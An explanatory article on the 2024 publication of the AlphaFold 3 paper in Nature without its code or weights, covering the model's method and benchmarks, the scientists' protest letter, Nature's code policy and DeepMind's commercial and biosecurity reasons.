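# The publication of AlphaFold 3 without its code

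## What did Nature publish in May 2024, and what was left out?

AlphaFold 3 is an artificial-intelligence model that predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA, drugs and other molecules. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, developed it with the drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs. On 8 May 2024, the journal *Nature* published their paper on it without the code that runs the model or its weights, the numbers learned in training that the code needs to make predictions. Other scientists could read a description of the method and use the model through a website that limited daily use. More than 1,000 of them signed a letter of protest, and in November 2024 DeepMind released the code to the public and the weights to approved academics.

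The signatories measured all this against AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind had released three years earlier with its code open to everyone.

### AlphaFold 2 and its open code

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does in a cell. Finding that shape by experiment can take as long as a PhD and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Google DeepMind's launch announcement, *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life’s molecules* (2024). Finding the sequence of amino acids is much cheaper, so biologists have long wanted to compute the shape from the sequence. They had examples to learn from because, over fifty years, experimenters had deposited about 140,000 protein structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, according to Quanta Magazine's *New AI Tools Predict How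 Life’s Building Blocks Assemble*.

AlphaFold 2 made the breakthrough in 2020 at CASP, a biennial contest to predict protein structures that experimenters have only just found. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) then described the method in *Nature*. *How our principles helped define AlphaFold’s release* (Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind decided to release it. The company consulted more than 30 outside experts and came to think the model would not make it meaningfully easier to do harm with proteins. Many of the experts argued that free and widespread access would do the most good. DeepMind published the code as open source, added an online notebook where anyone could paste a sequence, and worked with the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI) on a free database that grew to more than 200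 million predicted structures.

Other researchers started changing AlphaFold 2 almost at once. It handled single proteins, but in 2021 Yoshitaka Moriwaki and Minkyung Baek each posted online that a simple change to the input would make it predict how two proteins bind. DeepMind later trained a version for that purpose, AlphaFold-Multimer. Moriwaki then worked with Mirdita, Schütze and colleagues on a package, described in *ColabFold* (2022), that let people without a computing cluster run predictions from a browser. Other groups altered the input sequences to get several shapes from a model that normally gives one, or drew very large numbers of samples and kept the best. *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, the protest letter by Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues, adds protein design and large evolutionary studies to the list, and attributes all of this work to people being able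 to download the code and the trained models. DeepMind's team cites several of these projects in the AlphaFold 3 paper.

### How AlphaFold 3 works

Proteins usually act together with other molecules. John Jumper, who leads the AlphaFold team, told Quanta Magazine that at every talk on AlphaFold 2 he could almost guess that someone would ask how their protein interacted with DNA, a question he could not answer. AlphaFold 3 takes a list of molecules and predicts one joint structure for all of them. It covers every type of molecule in the Protein Data Bank except water, as EMBL-EBI's *Introducing AlphaFold 3* explains. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes the method.

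The user supplies the sequences of the proteins, DNA and RNA, and a description of each ligand (a molecule, such as a drug, that binds to a protein). The software divides this input into tokens, one for each amino acid or nucleotide and one for each atom of a ligand. It also searches databases for related sequences from other organisms and aligns them, because positions that tend to mutate together are often close together in the folded molecule. AlphaFold 2 relied heavily on these alignments, but AlphaFold 3 processes them in a much smaller module and passes on only the information that module adds to a table of token pairs.

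That table is central to the model. For *n* tokens it has *n* × *n* cells, and each cell holds 128 numbers describing how one token relates to another. A separate list holds 384 numbers for each token on its own. A protein of 300 amino acids with a 30-atom drug makes 330 tokens, so its table has 108,900 cells. The pairformer, the main part of the network, revises the table and the list in 48 successive blocks, each with its own weights. The result describes in detail which parts belong near which, but does not yet include coordinates.

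The diffusion module produces the coordinates, using the same method as image generators. In training, the developers took known structures, displaced the atoms at random and had the network predict where they belonged. The network had to learn local chemistry, such as bond geometry, when the displacements were small, and the overall arrangement when they were large. To make a prediction, the module starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a structure remains. A different random starting point, or seed, can give a different structure.

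A model of this kind can also produce neat-looking structure where the real protein is a loose strand. To counter this, the team added predictions from AlphaFold-Multimer, which represents loose regions as long extended loops, to the training data. AlphaFold 3 learned to do the same, which greatly reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

Finally, the model estimates its own errors, giving a confidence score for each atom and an expected error for the relative position of each pair of tokens. Abramson and colleagues found that these scores track real accuracy well. In most of their tests, they ran five seeds with five samples each and used the scores to select the top-ranked of the 25 predictions.

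### What the paper reported

The test that matters most for drug discovery used PoseBusters, a set of 428 structures of proteins with bound ligands, all released in 2021 or later. The standard AlphaFold 3 had trained on structures from as late as September 2021, so the team trained a separate copy with a cut-off two years earlier. They aligned each prediction with the true structure at the binding pocket and counted it as a success if the root-mean-square distance between the predicted and true positions of the ligand's atoms was less than 2 ångströms, which is not much more than the length of a chemical bond.

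AlphaFold 3 succeeded about 76% of the time. The best alternative managed 52%, and RoseTTAFold All-Atom, a comparable model from the University of Washington, 42%, in the figures that Quanta Magazine drew from the paper. (Google DeepMind announced this as "50% more accurate than the best traditional methods", which is roughly the ratio of 76 to 52. The gap in percentage points is 24.)

Traditional docking programs, which fit a ligand into a known protein structure, had an advantage in the comparison because they received information from the solved structure that nobody would have in a real project. AlphaFold 3 still beat Vina, a widely used docking program, and the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 2.27 × 10⁻¹³). However, the team did not remove test proteins that resembled ones in the training data, which favored AlphaFold 3. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a systems biologist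 at Columbia University, told Quanta Magazine that the test set was limited and not very challenging, and that he did not expect such high scores across the board.

Later work suggests he was right. Xu and colleagues built a benchmark called FoldBench that excluded targets closely resembling the training data. AlphaFold 3's success rate with ligands was 64.9%, nearly ten points ahead of the next model, but it did worse as the ligands grew less like those it had trained on. EMBL-EBI's *How have AlphaFold 3’s predictions been validated?* pairs this with an odder finding by Masters and colleagues, who mutated binding sites so that molecules such as ATP could no longer bind there. AlphaFold 3 still placed the molecules in the same spot. It seems to rely on remembered patterns at least as much as on the physics of binding, which is a worry for anyone designing a drug unlike existing ones.

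The paper's other results are more mixed. AlphaFold 3 was markedly better than AlphaFold-Multimer at predicting how antibodies bind their targets, but the team got that result by ranking predictions from 1,000 seeds instead of the usual five. On ten RNA structures from CASP, it outscored the automated systems but scored below the best entry that had help from human experts. Abramson and colleagues also report that the model got the handedness of a molecule wrong in 4.4% of the PoseBusters cases. It predicted the closed shape of the protein cereblon every time, even though cereblon is open when no ligand is bound to it.

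### What was public on 8 May 2024

"Releasing the model" can mean several different things, and the argument that followed is hard to follow without separating them.

| Layer | What it lets an outsider do | On 8 May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | Read the method and the results | Public |
| Pseudocode (a written description of the algorithm's steps that a computer cannot run) | Write a new program that follows the same steps | Public, in the supplement |
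| Inference code (the software that runs a trained model) | Run the model, given the weights, and modify how it runs | Not released |
| Weights | Get the predictions of DeepMind's own trained model | Not released |
| Training code | Train the model again, for instance on other data | Not released |
| Server access | Send jobs to DeepMind's copy of the model | Free, with limits |

The *Addendum* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024), which reported the release of the inference code that November, lists the pseudocode and the server as what had accompanied the original paper. The training data also came entirely from public databases, and the supplement included the model's predictions for the 428 structures in the PoseBusters set. In May 2024, a sceptical chemist could therefore check DeepMind's scoring on those structures but could not try the model on another of their own choosing.

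Pseudocode is much better than nothing. AlQuraishi thought the paper described the method in detail and said his group would try to reproduce it, though he also called the missing code "a big step back". But a program written from pseudocode starts with no weights, so whoever writes it has to train it from scratch, in this case through an initial stage and two rounds of fine-tuning. Wankowicz and colleagues expected the programming alone to take months, and doubted that anyone could fully validate the result without better access to the original.

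That left AlphaFold Server, DeepMind's free website for non-commercial predictions. At launch, DeepMind allowed each user ten predictions a day (The Decoder, 2024). Users could not enter their own ligands. They had to choose from a list of 20 natural metabolites and ions, according to Fraser (2024) in *AlphaFold3 Validation and the Role of Journals*. DeepMind also blocked some viral sequences.

The server was still useful to many biologists. Frank Uhlmann of the Francis Crick Institute in London, who had tried the model before launch, told Quanta Magazine that a prediction took about a week on his institute's computers and ten minutes on Google's. Someone studying a single protein and a stretch of DNA probably had more use for the server than for the code.

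The server's limits made it hard for outsiders to test the paper. Its ligand list excluded new drug-like molecules, so they could not test the central claim about ligands. The antibody result needed 1,000 seeds per complex. If each prediction on the server used one seed, a single complex would take a hundred days under the original daily limit, and the paper's antibody test had 71 complexes. Abramson and colleagues suggested that methods outsiders had developed for earlier versions, which alter the sequence alignments, might also help with the cereblon problem. But server users still could not supply their own alignments when EMBL-EBI's later guide, *AlphaFold Server*, was written, although DeepMind had by then raised the daily limit to 30 jobs. Elofsson's *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* records that the server was also the only way to use the model during the 2024 round of CASP.

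DeepMind gave Isomorphic Labs's drug discovery as its reason for the restrictions. Isomorphic began as a spinoff of DeepMind, and both belong to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Demis Hassabis, one of the paper's authors, headed both companies in 2024. Isomorphic's business was predicting how new drug-like molecules bind to proteins, which the server, limited to its ligand list, could not do. Isomorphic staff are among the paper's core contributors, and by launch day the company was already using AlphaFold 3, alongside other in-house models, to design drugs for itself and for pharmaceutical partners.

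### Nature's policy on code

*Ctrl alt share* (2015), an editorial in *Nature*'s sister journal *Scientific Data*, describes the core of the *Nature* journals' policy as a requirement that authors state where any custom code central to their findings is and how accessible it is. The AlphaFold 3 authors did so. Their code availability statement, reproduced in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability*, offers a server for non-commercial use only, "with restrictions on allowed ligands and covalent modifications". It adds: "Pseudocode describing the algorithms is available in the Supplementary Information."

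In addition to a declaration about code availability, *Nature* requires authors to make their code "promptly available to readers without undue qualifications", as Bryce Johnson, a doctoral student in computer science, quotes the policy in Undark's *Why AlphaFold 3 Needs to Be Open Source*. Pseudocode and access to ten predictions a day do not appear to meet that standard.

The paper therefore needed an exception, and *Nature* leaves exceptions to its editors. Magdalena Skipper, the editor in chief, described the policy to Retraction Watch in softer terms, saying it was meant to make data, materials and code available "upon reasonable request". She said that the journal accepts that authors cannot always share code openly, and that editors consider many factors, including biosecurity, before working with authors on substitutes such as pseudocode. *Nature* likewise said in an editorial on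 22 May that its editors may decide whether authors have to release all their code. Skipper did not say how much each factor counts or which ones decided this case. Because the editors have such wide discretion, it is difficult to show that they broke the policy. The protesters complained that the editors had failed to enforce it and would not have been so lenient with everyone.

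## Why did scientists protest, and how did Nature and DeepMind respond?

The protest began the day the AlphaFold 3 paper appeared. Stephanie Wankowicz, a computational biologist at the University of California, San Francisco, told the biotechnology magazine GEN that within an hour, structural and chemical biologists were emailing each other to ask how anyone could test the paper's claims. On 11 May 2024, three days after publication, she and colleagues posted an open letter to *Nature*'s editors with a form for others to sign. The letter's ten authors included James Fraser, from the same university, and Roland Dunbrack of Fox Chase Cancer Center in Philadelphia, who had reviewed the paper for *Nature*.

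The ten scientists conceded that companies have a right to profit from their inventions, and that what DeepMind had disclosed would have been fine for an announcement on a company website. They objected to *Nature* publishing it as a paper. Readers expect a paper in the journal to be something other scientists can check and build on, and the ten did not think this one qualified.

### Review without the code

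While reviewing the paper, Dunbrack repeatedly asked for the code but never got it. He told GEN that his report described how other laboratories had used AlphaFold 2's open code to set up easier servers, run predictions in bulk, and develop methods for particular kinds of protein, none of which DeepMind had provided directly. He told the editors that publishing without code "would be a mistake". The authors then revised the paper, and *Nature* published it without showing him the revision, although he contacted the journal several times. Fraser wrote that the journal had "ghosted" Dunbrack.

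This is Dunbrack's account, and editors are free to overrule a reviewer. Magdalena Skipper, Nature's editor in chief, told Retraction Watch that reviewers see the pseudocode in such cases. That does not answer Dunbrack's objection, because a reviewer can use pseudocode to judge whether a method makes sense, but not to run the model on a complex they know well and see whether it fails. Masters and colleagues later ran a test of this kind, using mutated binding sites.

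Having the code would not have guaranteed a better review. Only about 25% of reviewers say they have checked a paper's code, according to *Supporting Open Code* (Pastrana, 2026), a presentation by a vice president at *Nature*'s publisher, Springer Nature. But a reviewer who keeps asking for the code is presumably more likely than most to run it.

### Claims that readers could not test

The claim about drug-like molecules was based on the PoseBusters test of 428 structures. Repeating that test on AlphaFold Server would have taken 43 days, at ten jobs a day and one job per structure. If each job used a single seed, running five seeds per structure, as DeepMind's team did in most of its tests, would have taken 214 days.

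The daily cap was the weaker part of this complaint. DeepMind soon raised it to 20, and a reader commenting on the Retraction Watch article pointed out that a dozen students with their own logins could run about 7,000 structures a month. At that rate, the 428 structures would take two days. The main obstacle was that most of the benchmark's ligands were not on the permitted list, which extra logins could not change. Two weeks after publication, Fraser wrote that scientists still could not reproduce the paper's figures. He called it disingenuous of *Nature* to describe the tool as free for non-commercial work to anyone with a Google account.

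### Work that nobody could build on

Dunbrack thought the server would suit a cell biologist who wanted to look up a couple of protein interactions. But he called the release "a big step backwards" for people who develop new methods, because they need to run predictions in bulk and change how the program works.

Mohammed AlQuraishi, a systems biologist at Columbia University, was more concerned about the weights. He told GEN that after AlphaFold 2 came out, many people studied when it succeeded and when it failed, which taught them something about what such systems learn. His own group had just published OpenFold, a version of AlphaFold 2 that outsiders can train, and had used it to test how well the method predicts shapes missing from its training data. A model trained only on alpha helices, a very common coiled shape in proteins, could still predict the rough geometry of beta sheets, a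 very common flat one. For AlphaFold 3, AlQuraishi said, research into the system's behavior would have to wait until DeepMind released the weights or someone reproduced the results.

His group had already started to rebuild AlphaFold 3 from the pseudocode. Wankowicz and colleagues thought this would waste months, since working code already existed. They also noted that training is becoming too expensive for universities, which leaves much of this research to companies. The cost seems the more serious problem, because the rebuilt program can't predict structures without training.

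### Rules for some authors

The letter's last complaint was that *Nature* had not enforced its own rules on giving code to reviewers and making it available at publication. The letter linked to archived copies of the two policy pages and said that journals should apply such rules "regardless of who the authors are".

Many scientists evidently recognized this from experience, but the letter contains little evidence for it. An academic paper that *Nature* had rejected for lack of code would help show unequal treatment, but the letter does not name one. AlQuraishi was a little more careful, describing a "seemingly double standard" to GEN.

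### The six-month promise

The letter was addressed to *Nature*, but DeepMind responded first. Max Jaderberg, chief AI officer at Isomorphic Labs, and Pushmeet Kohli, DeepMind's vice president of research, announced on X that they were working on releasing the model, including the weights, for academic use within six months. By then the letter had more than 500 signatures, according to a footnote that Wankowicz and colleagues added. The footnote appears in the version that lists signatories up to the morning of 14 May, so the announcement came within about three days of the letter's first posting. Wankowicz and colleagues formally submitted the letter to *Nature* on 14 May, and the journal responded in an editorial on 22 May. The final version of the letter has more than 1,000 signatures, collected up to 28 May, including those of the Nobel laureates Carolyn Bertozzi and Michael Levitt and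 a few people from drug companies such as GSK.

Fraser was sure that the letter had prompted DeepMind's promise. He called the announcement a reversal, because Kohli had only just told *Nature*'s reporters that DeepMind had to balance access against Isomorphic's commercial work. DeepMind did not explain its decision, and when GEN asked for further comment, the company referred it to the server's list of frequently asked questions. DeepMind may have intended some later release all along, but the protest probably influenced its decision to set a public deadline that week.

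The promise was also narrower than what the protesters wanted. It covered academic use, which left out companies, and it did not mention training code, which scientists would need to repeat an experiment like OpenFold's. Bryce Johnson, the doctoral student who wrote about the case in Undark, welcomed it but noted that a post on X does not bind anyone and that this one was vague about the details. (DeepMind did release the code just inside the six months, on 11 November, as Goddard (2024), in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*, told a software mailing list.)

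### Nature's defense and the replies

By the time *Nature*'s editors replied at length, DeepMind had partly conceded to its critics by promising to release the code. The editors called the promise "an important step" and said they would update the paper once the code was out. They still defended their original decision to publish without it.

According to GEN and Undark, Nature's editors pointed out that companies pay for most of the world's research and that most of this work never appears in a peer-reviewed journal. The editors thought it important for journals to work with company scientists so that these scientists submit their research for review. They wrote that this spreads knowledge and helps others verify and reproduce it. They also admitted that the tool had limits, and presented the decision not to publish the code as an opportunity for conversation.

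If a journal requires full code, a company that wants to protect its work can decline to submit, and the public may then get much less. The critics gave this risk too little weight. The AlphaFold 3 paper included usable pseudocode and the model's benchmark predictions, and reported some of the model's failures, none of which a company announcement has to contain. Outsiders cannot tell how much of this was included because of the reviewers, but partial disclosure that experts have read critically is probably worth more than a press release.

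AlQuraishi answered that academics have to provide the code behind their work, and that if an industrial laboratory is exempt, openness may decline across the field. Anshul Kundaje, a geneticist and computer scientist at Stanford University, accepted in a letter to *Nature* that companies are not obliged to share their code. But he objected to *Nature* presenting the result as a verifiable scientific publication, and called it "an advertisement and at best a white paper".

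The Morgridge Institute's *Grad student contemplates open-source conflicts with new AI software* mentions that Johnson works in the laboratory of Anthony Gitter, one of the open letter's ten authors, so he is not an outside observer. But he made the most practical suggestion. DeepMind could have posted the paper on bioRxiv, a site for papers that have not been peer reviewed, and left it there until everything needed to reproduce the results was public. Or it could have written a blog post, as OpenAI did for its video model Sora. A blog post would have been a poor substitute for anyone who wanted to rebuild the system, but a preprint could have included the same methods and pseudocode as the *Nature* paper. DeepMind would have lost *Nature*'s prestige and its peer review, which the letter's authors considered compromised anyway.

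*Nature*'s prestige gave its editors some bargaining power. Fraser wrote that many companies want the journal's "stamp" of approval, and he dismissed the idea that they would stop publishing if they had to follow the same rules as everyone else. After all, a little pressure from the community had changed DeepMind's mind within days.

That is good evidence, though not conclusive. DeepMind made its promise after the paper was out, and it might have published elsewhere if the editors had demanded the same thing beforehand. But the promise shows that DeepMind thought it could give academics the model without ruining Isomorphic's business. Before accepting the paper, the editors could at least have asked for a dated commitment to that release, or for confidential access for the reviewers. If they did ask, neither *Nature* nor DeepMind has said so.

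### The breast-cancer paper of 2020

*Nature* had dealt with a very similar complaint four years earlier. In January 2020 it published, without code, a paper by McKinney and colleagues at Google on a system that detected breast cancer in screening images and, in some settings, outperformed radiologists. The researchers said the training code depended too heavily on Google's internal tools and hardware to release, and that their written description was detailed enough for others to replicate the work.

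Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues checked that claim in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence* (2020), which *Nature* itself published. They looked for six basic training settings, such as the learning rate, for each of the system's three networks, and found eight entries missing and another unclear. The paper describing the system also left out the settings for the random alterations made to images during training, which can change the results considerably. The critics concluded that withholding so much had turned a scientific publication into "a promotion of a closed technology". Kundaje was one of them, which may be why his 2024 complaint is so similar. Three more of the critics, Benjamin Haibe-Kains, Casey Greene and Michael Hoffman, signed the AlphaFold 3 letter.

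According to The Batch's *Pushing for Reproducible Research*, Google's researchers replied that the missing details were "of scant scientific value" and that keeping the model private was part of building a sustainable venture. They withheld part of the data to protect patients' privacy.

The AlphaFold 3 paper did better on most of these points, since its training data were public and it included pseudocode. Still, the 2020 exchange weakens *Nature*'s position somewhat, because the editors had known for years that this kind of exception would cause trouble. They also had a possible compromise from Haibe-Kains and colleagues, who proposed that when authors cannot share a dataset with everyone, they should at least let a few independent specialists use it to verify the analysis. The same arrangement would have worked for AlphaFold 3's code and weights.

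### What Nature has changed since

The clearest change is that *Nature* now automatically publishes the reviewers' reports and the authors' replies with every research paper it accepts, if the paper was submitted on or after 16 June 2025. Springer Nature announced this in *Transparent peer review (TPR) now standard for all newly submitted research papers* (2025). From 2020 until then, authors could choose whether to publish them. Reviewers stay anonymous unless they decide otherwise. Had this rule applied to the AlphaFold 3 paper, readers could have seen Dunbrack's objection and the authors' reply on the day it came out, but they would still not have had the code.

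The rules on code have changed less. *Springer Nature announces unified open code policy*, in Information Today, reports that the publisher has introduced a single code policy for all its journals, but that journals that already had one keep their own. *Our Code Policy* now states that reviewers may ask for the code they need and that the *Nature* journals require authors to submit it for review. The letter already cited a rule on code for reviewers in May 2024, so the problem then was enforcement, which a clearer rule does not solve. The publisher "strongly" encourages authors to make their code public but recognizes that they cannot always do so. It gives the privacy of study participants as an example of a good reason, but does not say whether a company's commercial plans would count.

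Specialized journals, at least, can enforce code sharing strictly. *Nature Computational Science*, which Springer Nature launched in 2021, requires code during review and presses authors to publish it. Pastrana counted 205 research articles there, and all of them had public code. *Nature*'s own editors have continued their invitation to companies. Their September 2025 editorial "Bring us your LLMs", listed in Nature's *Volume 645 Number 8081*, welcomed the peer review of the Chinese language model DeepSeek-R1 as a step towards transparency. That was an easier case because DeepSeek had already put the model's weights online.

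In October 2026, Springer Nature and DeepMind announced that they were designing an AI assistant for peer reviewers (*Springer Nature and Google DeepMind collaborate to enhance the peer review experience*, 2026). The partnership will probably not reassure people who already thought *Nature* was too lenient with DeepMind, though it is not evidence about what the editors did in 2024.

The non-profit publisher PLOS has a more explicit policy. Authors should make relevant code available to editors and reviewers from submission, and must declare any restrictions on sharing it in their cover letter. The policy accepts restrictions for reasons such as ethical limits, legal limits like contracts, and concerns about dual use (the code could be used for harm as well as good), but its examples do not include protecting a company's commercial advantage.

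## Was the code withheld for biosecurity or for commercial reasons?

DeepMind withheld the code and *Nature* published the paper without it, possibly for different reasons. DeepMind said its reasons were commercial. *Nature*'s are harder to establish, because its editor in chief said the journal considers biosecurity (here, mainly protection against deliberate misuse of biology) but did not say whether it mattered in this case.

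### What Kohli, Jumper and Skipper said

Pushmeet Kohli gave DeepMind's reason for withholding the code to *Nature*'s news reporters on 8 May 2024, the day the paper came out. He said DeepMind wanted scientists to have access while "not compromising Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery", as quoted by The Decoder.

On the same day John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold team, addressed the risk of bioweapons, which Kohli had not raised. Kahn (2024), in *Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs reveal AI*, a report for Fortune, paraphrases him as saying that the two companies had consulted more than 50 experts and concluded that the model's benefits to science far outweighed the marginal risk of it helping someone make a bioweapon. Kahn's next paragraph, still under the heading "Bioweapons worries", reports that outsiders could use the model only through a website. Kahn does not report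 Jumper or anyone else at DeepMind calling this a safety measure, though a reader could easily take it for one.

In her statement to Retraction Watch on 14 May, Magdalena Skipper, *Nature*'s editor in chief, named only "the potential implications for biosecurity and the ethical challenges this presents" among the many factors that the journal weighs. She was describing such decisions in general and did not say that AlphaFold 3 was dangerous. But she was responding to a complaint about AlphaFold 3, and Bryce Johnson, writing in Undark, thought she was suggesting that biosecurity was the reason for withholding the code. He pointed out that DeepMind itself had never given that reason.

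Skipper and Jumper did not strictly contradict each other, since *Nature*'s editors could have considered the biosecurity risk and found it small. But a small risk would hardly justify the exception, and Skipper offered no other justification. The editors also welcomed DeepMind's promise to give academics the weights, which would be odd if they had agreed to leave out the code because they feared misuse.

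### DeepMind's own assessment

DeepMind had set out its view of the risk in *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3*, published alongside the model on 8 May. Its eight authors include Griffin, Howard, Kohli and Jumper. They define biosecurity broadly enough to include natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents, and they spend several pages on benefits. One example is a team at Oxford that used AlphaFold to help work out the structure of a malaria protein, a promising vaccine target.

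Griffin and colleagues consider two threats of deliberate harm. The first is that a chatbot might give an attacker useful information, which does not apply to AlphaFold 3 because it is not a language model. The second is that specialized biological models, especially those that design new proteins, could help someone engineer a more harmful or more transmissible pathogen, or a more harmful toxin. Some experts worry about this, while others reply that it is technically very hard and that an attacker would have easier options without AI. Griffin and colleagues knew of no credible report that anyone had tried it.

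They then argue that AlphaFold 3 belongs in neither group, because it predicts the structure of molecules the user enters and cannot design new proteins or other molecules. This is true, but its predictions can still help people design molecules. On the same day, Isomorphic Labs' *Rational drug design with AlphaFold 3* described how the model helps the company's drug designers by quickly predicting how molecules fit together. A program that can check candidate molecules is useful to a designer even if it didn't create them.

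A better argument is that predicting a structure is only a small part of developing a working molecule. Derek Lowe, a medicinal chemist quoted by GEN, warned at the time that a better structure does not lead directly to a drug, or improve a drug's chances of passing toxicity tests or surviving in the bloodstream. Someone who wanted to cause harm would have similar difficulty getting from a prediction to a working molecule. Kahn similarly argues that users need a good understanding of biology and then have to produce the molecule in a laboratory.

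For DeepMind's review, its Responsible Development and Innovation team worked with the AlphaFold developers and outside experts to identify possible harms and benefits and estimate the likelihood and size of each. DeepMind's internal Responsibility & Safety Council then reviewed the result and gave feedback on the release. The reviewers also compared AlphaFold 3 with what anyone could already use, including other AI tools and the Protein Data Bank, which holds many structures from viruses and other pathogens.

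Griffin and colleagues concluded that the model "can be safely released". They found no "material uplift" in risk compared with other readily available, state-of-the-art structure prediction tools. Uplift is how much a tool increases someone's ability to cause harm.

It is hard to know how much weight this finding deserves. DeepMind was judging its own product on launch day, and it published a description of the process and the conclusion without the experts' names, the scenarios they considered, any test results or a definition of "material". The finding is also slightly at odds with the *Nature* paper, which reported a large lead over existing tools in predicting how ligands bind. Both can be true if predicting structures is not what holds attackers back, but readers have to take DeepMind's word for that.

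The document is good evidence about motive, though. A company withholding its code for commercial reasons could have used biosecurity as a respectable excuse, but DeepMind's staff publicly gave up that excuse on the day they most needed one.

### How many experts considered AlphaFold 3?

Griffin and colleagues write that DeepMind consulted more than 50 experts over the whole course of AlphaFold's development, not just on AlphaFold 3, in fields ranging from DNA synthesis to virology and national security. That total seems likely to include the 30 or more advisers on AlphaFold 2 whom Kavukcuoglu and colleagues mention. If so, DeepMind may have added only about 20 people for everything since.

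Some of the first 30 may have advised again. Griffin and colleagues do not say how many of the 50 considered AlphaFold 3 in particular, or whether DeepMind asked any of them about letting people download it. DeepMind has described only one case of expert advice on openness in any detail, the earlier advice in favor of free access to AlphaFold 2.

### The trial with viral sequences

DeepMind did give a safety reason for one restriction. It blocked what Griffin and colleagues call "a small number of viral protein sequences" on AlphaFold Server. They present the block as a trial to help them learn how to screen requests to future, more powerful models, and do not claim that AlphaFold 3 itself needed it.

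The idea resembles a precaution taken by companies that make DNA to order. Members of their consortium commit to screening the sequences customers request. Griffin and colleagues regard screening requests to an AI model as a distinct and unsolved problem. Too broad a filter would hinder people working on vaccines and antiviral drugs, so the group wanted to minimize false alarms and invited feedback.

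EMBL-EBI's *A step-by-step guide to generating predictions with AlphaFold Server* says that a job can fail if its sequence is highly similar to one from a viral pathogen on a restricted list. Fewer than 0.1% of jobs fail for any reason, including technical faults, so the filter stops fewer than one in a thousand. This low rate is consistent with the narrow trial DeepMind described, but it does not show whether the filter has ever stopped anyone dangerous.

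### Which reason fits the restrictions

The restrictions are also evidence of the motive, because a company worried about competitors would restrict different things than one worried about attackers.

| Restriction in May 2024 | Does it protect Isomorphic's business? | Does it hinder misuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Users can choose ligands only from a short list | Yes, because new drug-like molecules are its business | Somewhat, because it also rules out most toxic chemicals |
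| No commercial use | Yes | Barely, because an attacker need not be a company |
| Ten predictions a day | Somewhat, because drug discovery needs many predictions | A little |
| Some viral sequences blocked | No | Yes |
| Code and weights withheld | Yes | Possibly |

The ligand limit matters most because users of the server could not enter new small molecules, and Isomorphic had partnerships to discover small-molecule drugs. It had signed these partnerships, its first with drug companies, in January 2024, four months before the launch. BioWorld valued the one with Eli Lilly at $1.75 billion and the one with Novartis at $1.24 billion.

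The server's limit on ligands could have served both purposes. The code DeepMind released in November accepts a wider range of ligands than the server does, according to Google DeepMind's main page for the code, but the weights remain off limits for commercial use. DeepMind was therefore willing to let academics model new molecules while still refusing companies, a choice that commercial interest explains better than fear of misuse does.

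There are also signs that DeepMind was under pressure to earn money. In August 2026, Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* mentioned reports that Demis Hassabis's decision to make AlphaFold widely available for free had caused friction inside Google, which gained prestige from it but little direct revenue. The account is secondhand, and the article does not say when the friction began. But DeepMind has since put similar terms on AlphaGenome, a model that interprets DNA. Google's *AlphaGenome Model Terms of Use* bar commercial use and let Google decide which organizations get the weights.

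### The case for caution

DeepMind's motive does not settle whether releasing the weights in May 2024 would have been safe. Even if the company withheld them for selfish reasons, other people could have had good reasons to want them withheld.

Whoever runs a server can check every request, refuse some and close a user's account, but loses that control once people have the weights on their own computers. Even if DeepMind had built its viral filter into the released code, users could have removed it.

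Some organizations use this control much more than DeepMind did. Biohub, a research organization that hosts biological AI models, forbids users in its *Acceptable Use Policy* to reconstruct dangerous sequences or bypass Biohub's filters. Scientists who need to work with restricted sequences can apply through its *Request for Research Access*, and approval can take up to 30 days. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes adapting anti-money-laundering rules, which require banks to verify customers' identities before serving them and to monitor for suspicious patterns afterwards. At least the monitoring requires the model to stay on the provider's computers.

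The 2024 assessment does not fully answer this concern, because it dealt with a launch through the server. Griffin and colleagues list secure storage on Google's infrastructure among their precautions, and the viral filter worked only there. When they wrote that AlphaFold 3 could be "safely released", they may not have had downloadable weights in mind. Some of their reasoning would still apply, because AlphaFold 2's weights were already public and an attacker could download a capable tool either way. But anyone who has a model's weights can also train it further on data they choose, which the server did not allow.

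DeepMind could have dealt with this by publishing a new assessment when it released the weights in November. Its main page for the released code explains how to apply for the weights, sets out the licenses and warns against clinical use, but contains no biosecurity assessment. The company may well have repeated its review internally. If so, even a short public account would have shown outsiders whether it thought the server's protections mattered.

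### Three cases with a named hazard

Developers who withhold something for safety can name the hazard and keep back the part that creates it, as DeepMind did eight months before AlphaFold 3. In September 2023, it published AlphaMissense in *Science*, a model that predicts whether a change to a single amino acid in a human protein is likely to cause disease. DeepMind released the code but withheld the weights to "prevent use in potentially unsafe applications", according to the paper, as quoted by Undark. Ecosyste.ms' *AlphaMissense*, a copy of the project's page, confirms that the package includes the model's code and the steps for preparing its input, but not the trained weights.

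DeepMind also published AlphaMissense's predictions for every possible change of this kind in human proteins, and made them free for both researchers and commercial users (Google DeepMind, 2023). Scientists therefore had the predictions most of them wanted, but could not run the trained model on other proteins, such as those of a virus. This restriction applied equally to drug companies and universities, whereas with AlphaFold 3 DeepMind set different rules for commercial and non-commercial users.

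Johnson thought *Nature* should have demanded a release like AlphaMissense's if biosecurity was really the concern. Other scientists could then have examined the code, but anyone who wanted a working copy would have had to train the model from scratch. He accepted that training would be slow and expensive, which is also why it would deter misuse. But such a release would not have stopped a well-funded group, and it would have left academics without the weights they were asking for.

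The developers of Evo 2, a 2025 model trained on DNA from across the tree of life, instead left viruses that infect humans out of the training data and let anyone download the weights. *AI and biosecurity* (2024) recounts an earlier warning by the creators of the first Evo that their model could speed up the development of harmful synthetic microorganisms. Three of the article's authors had also worked on Evo.

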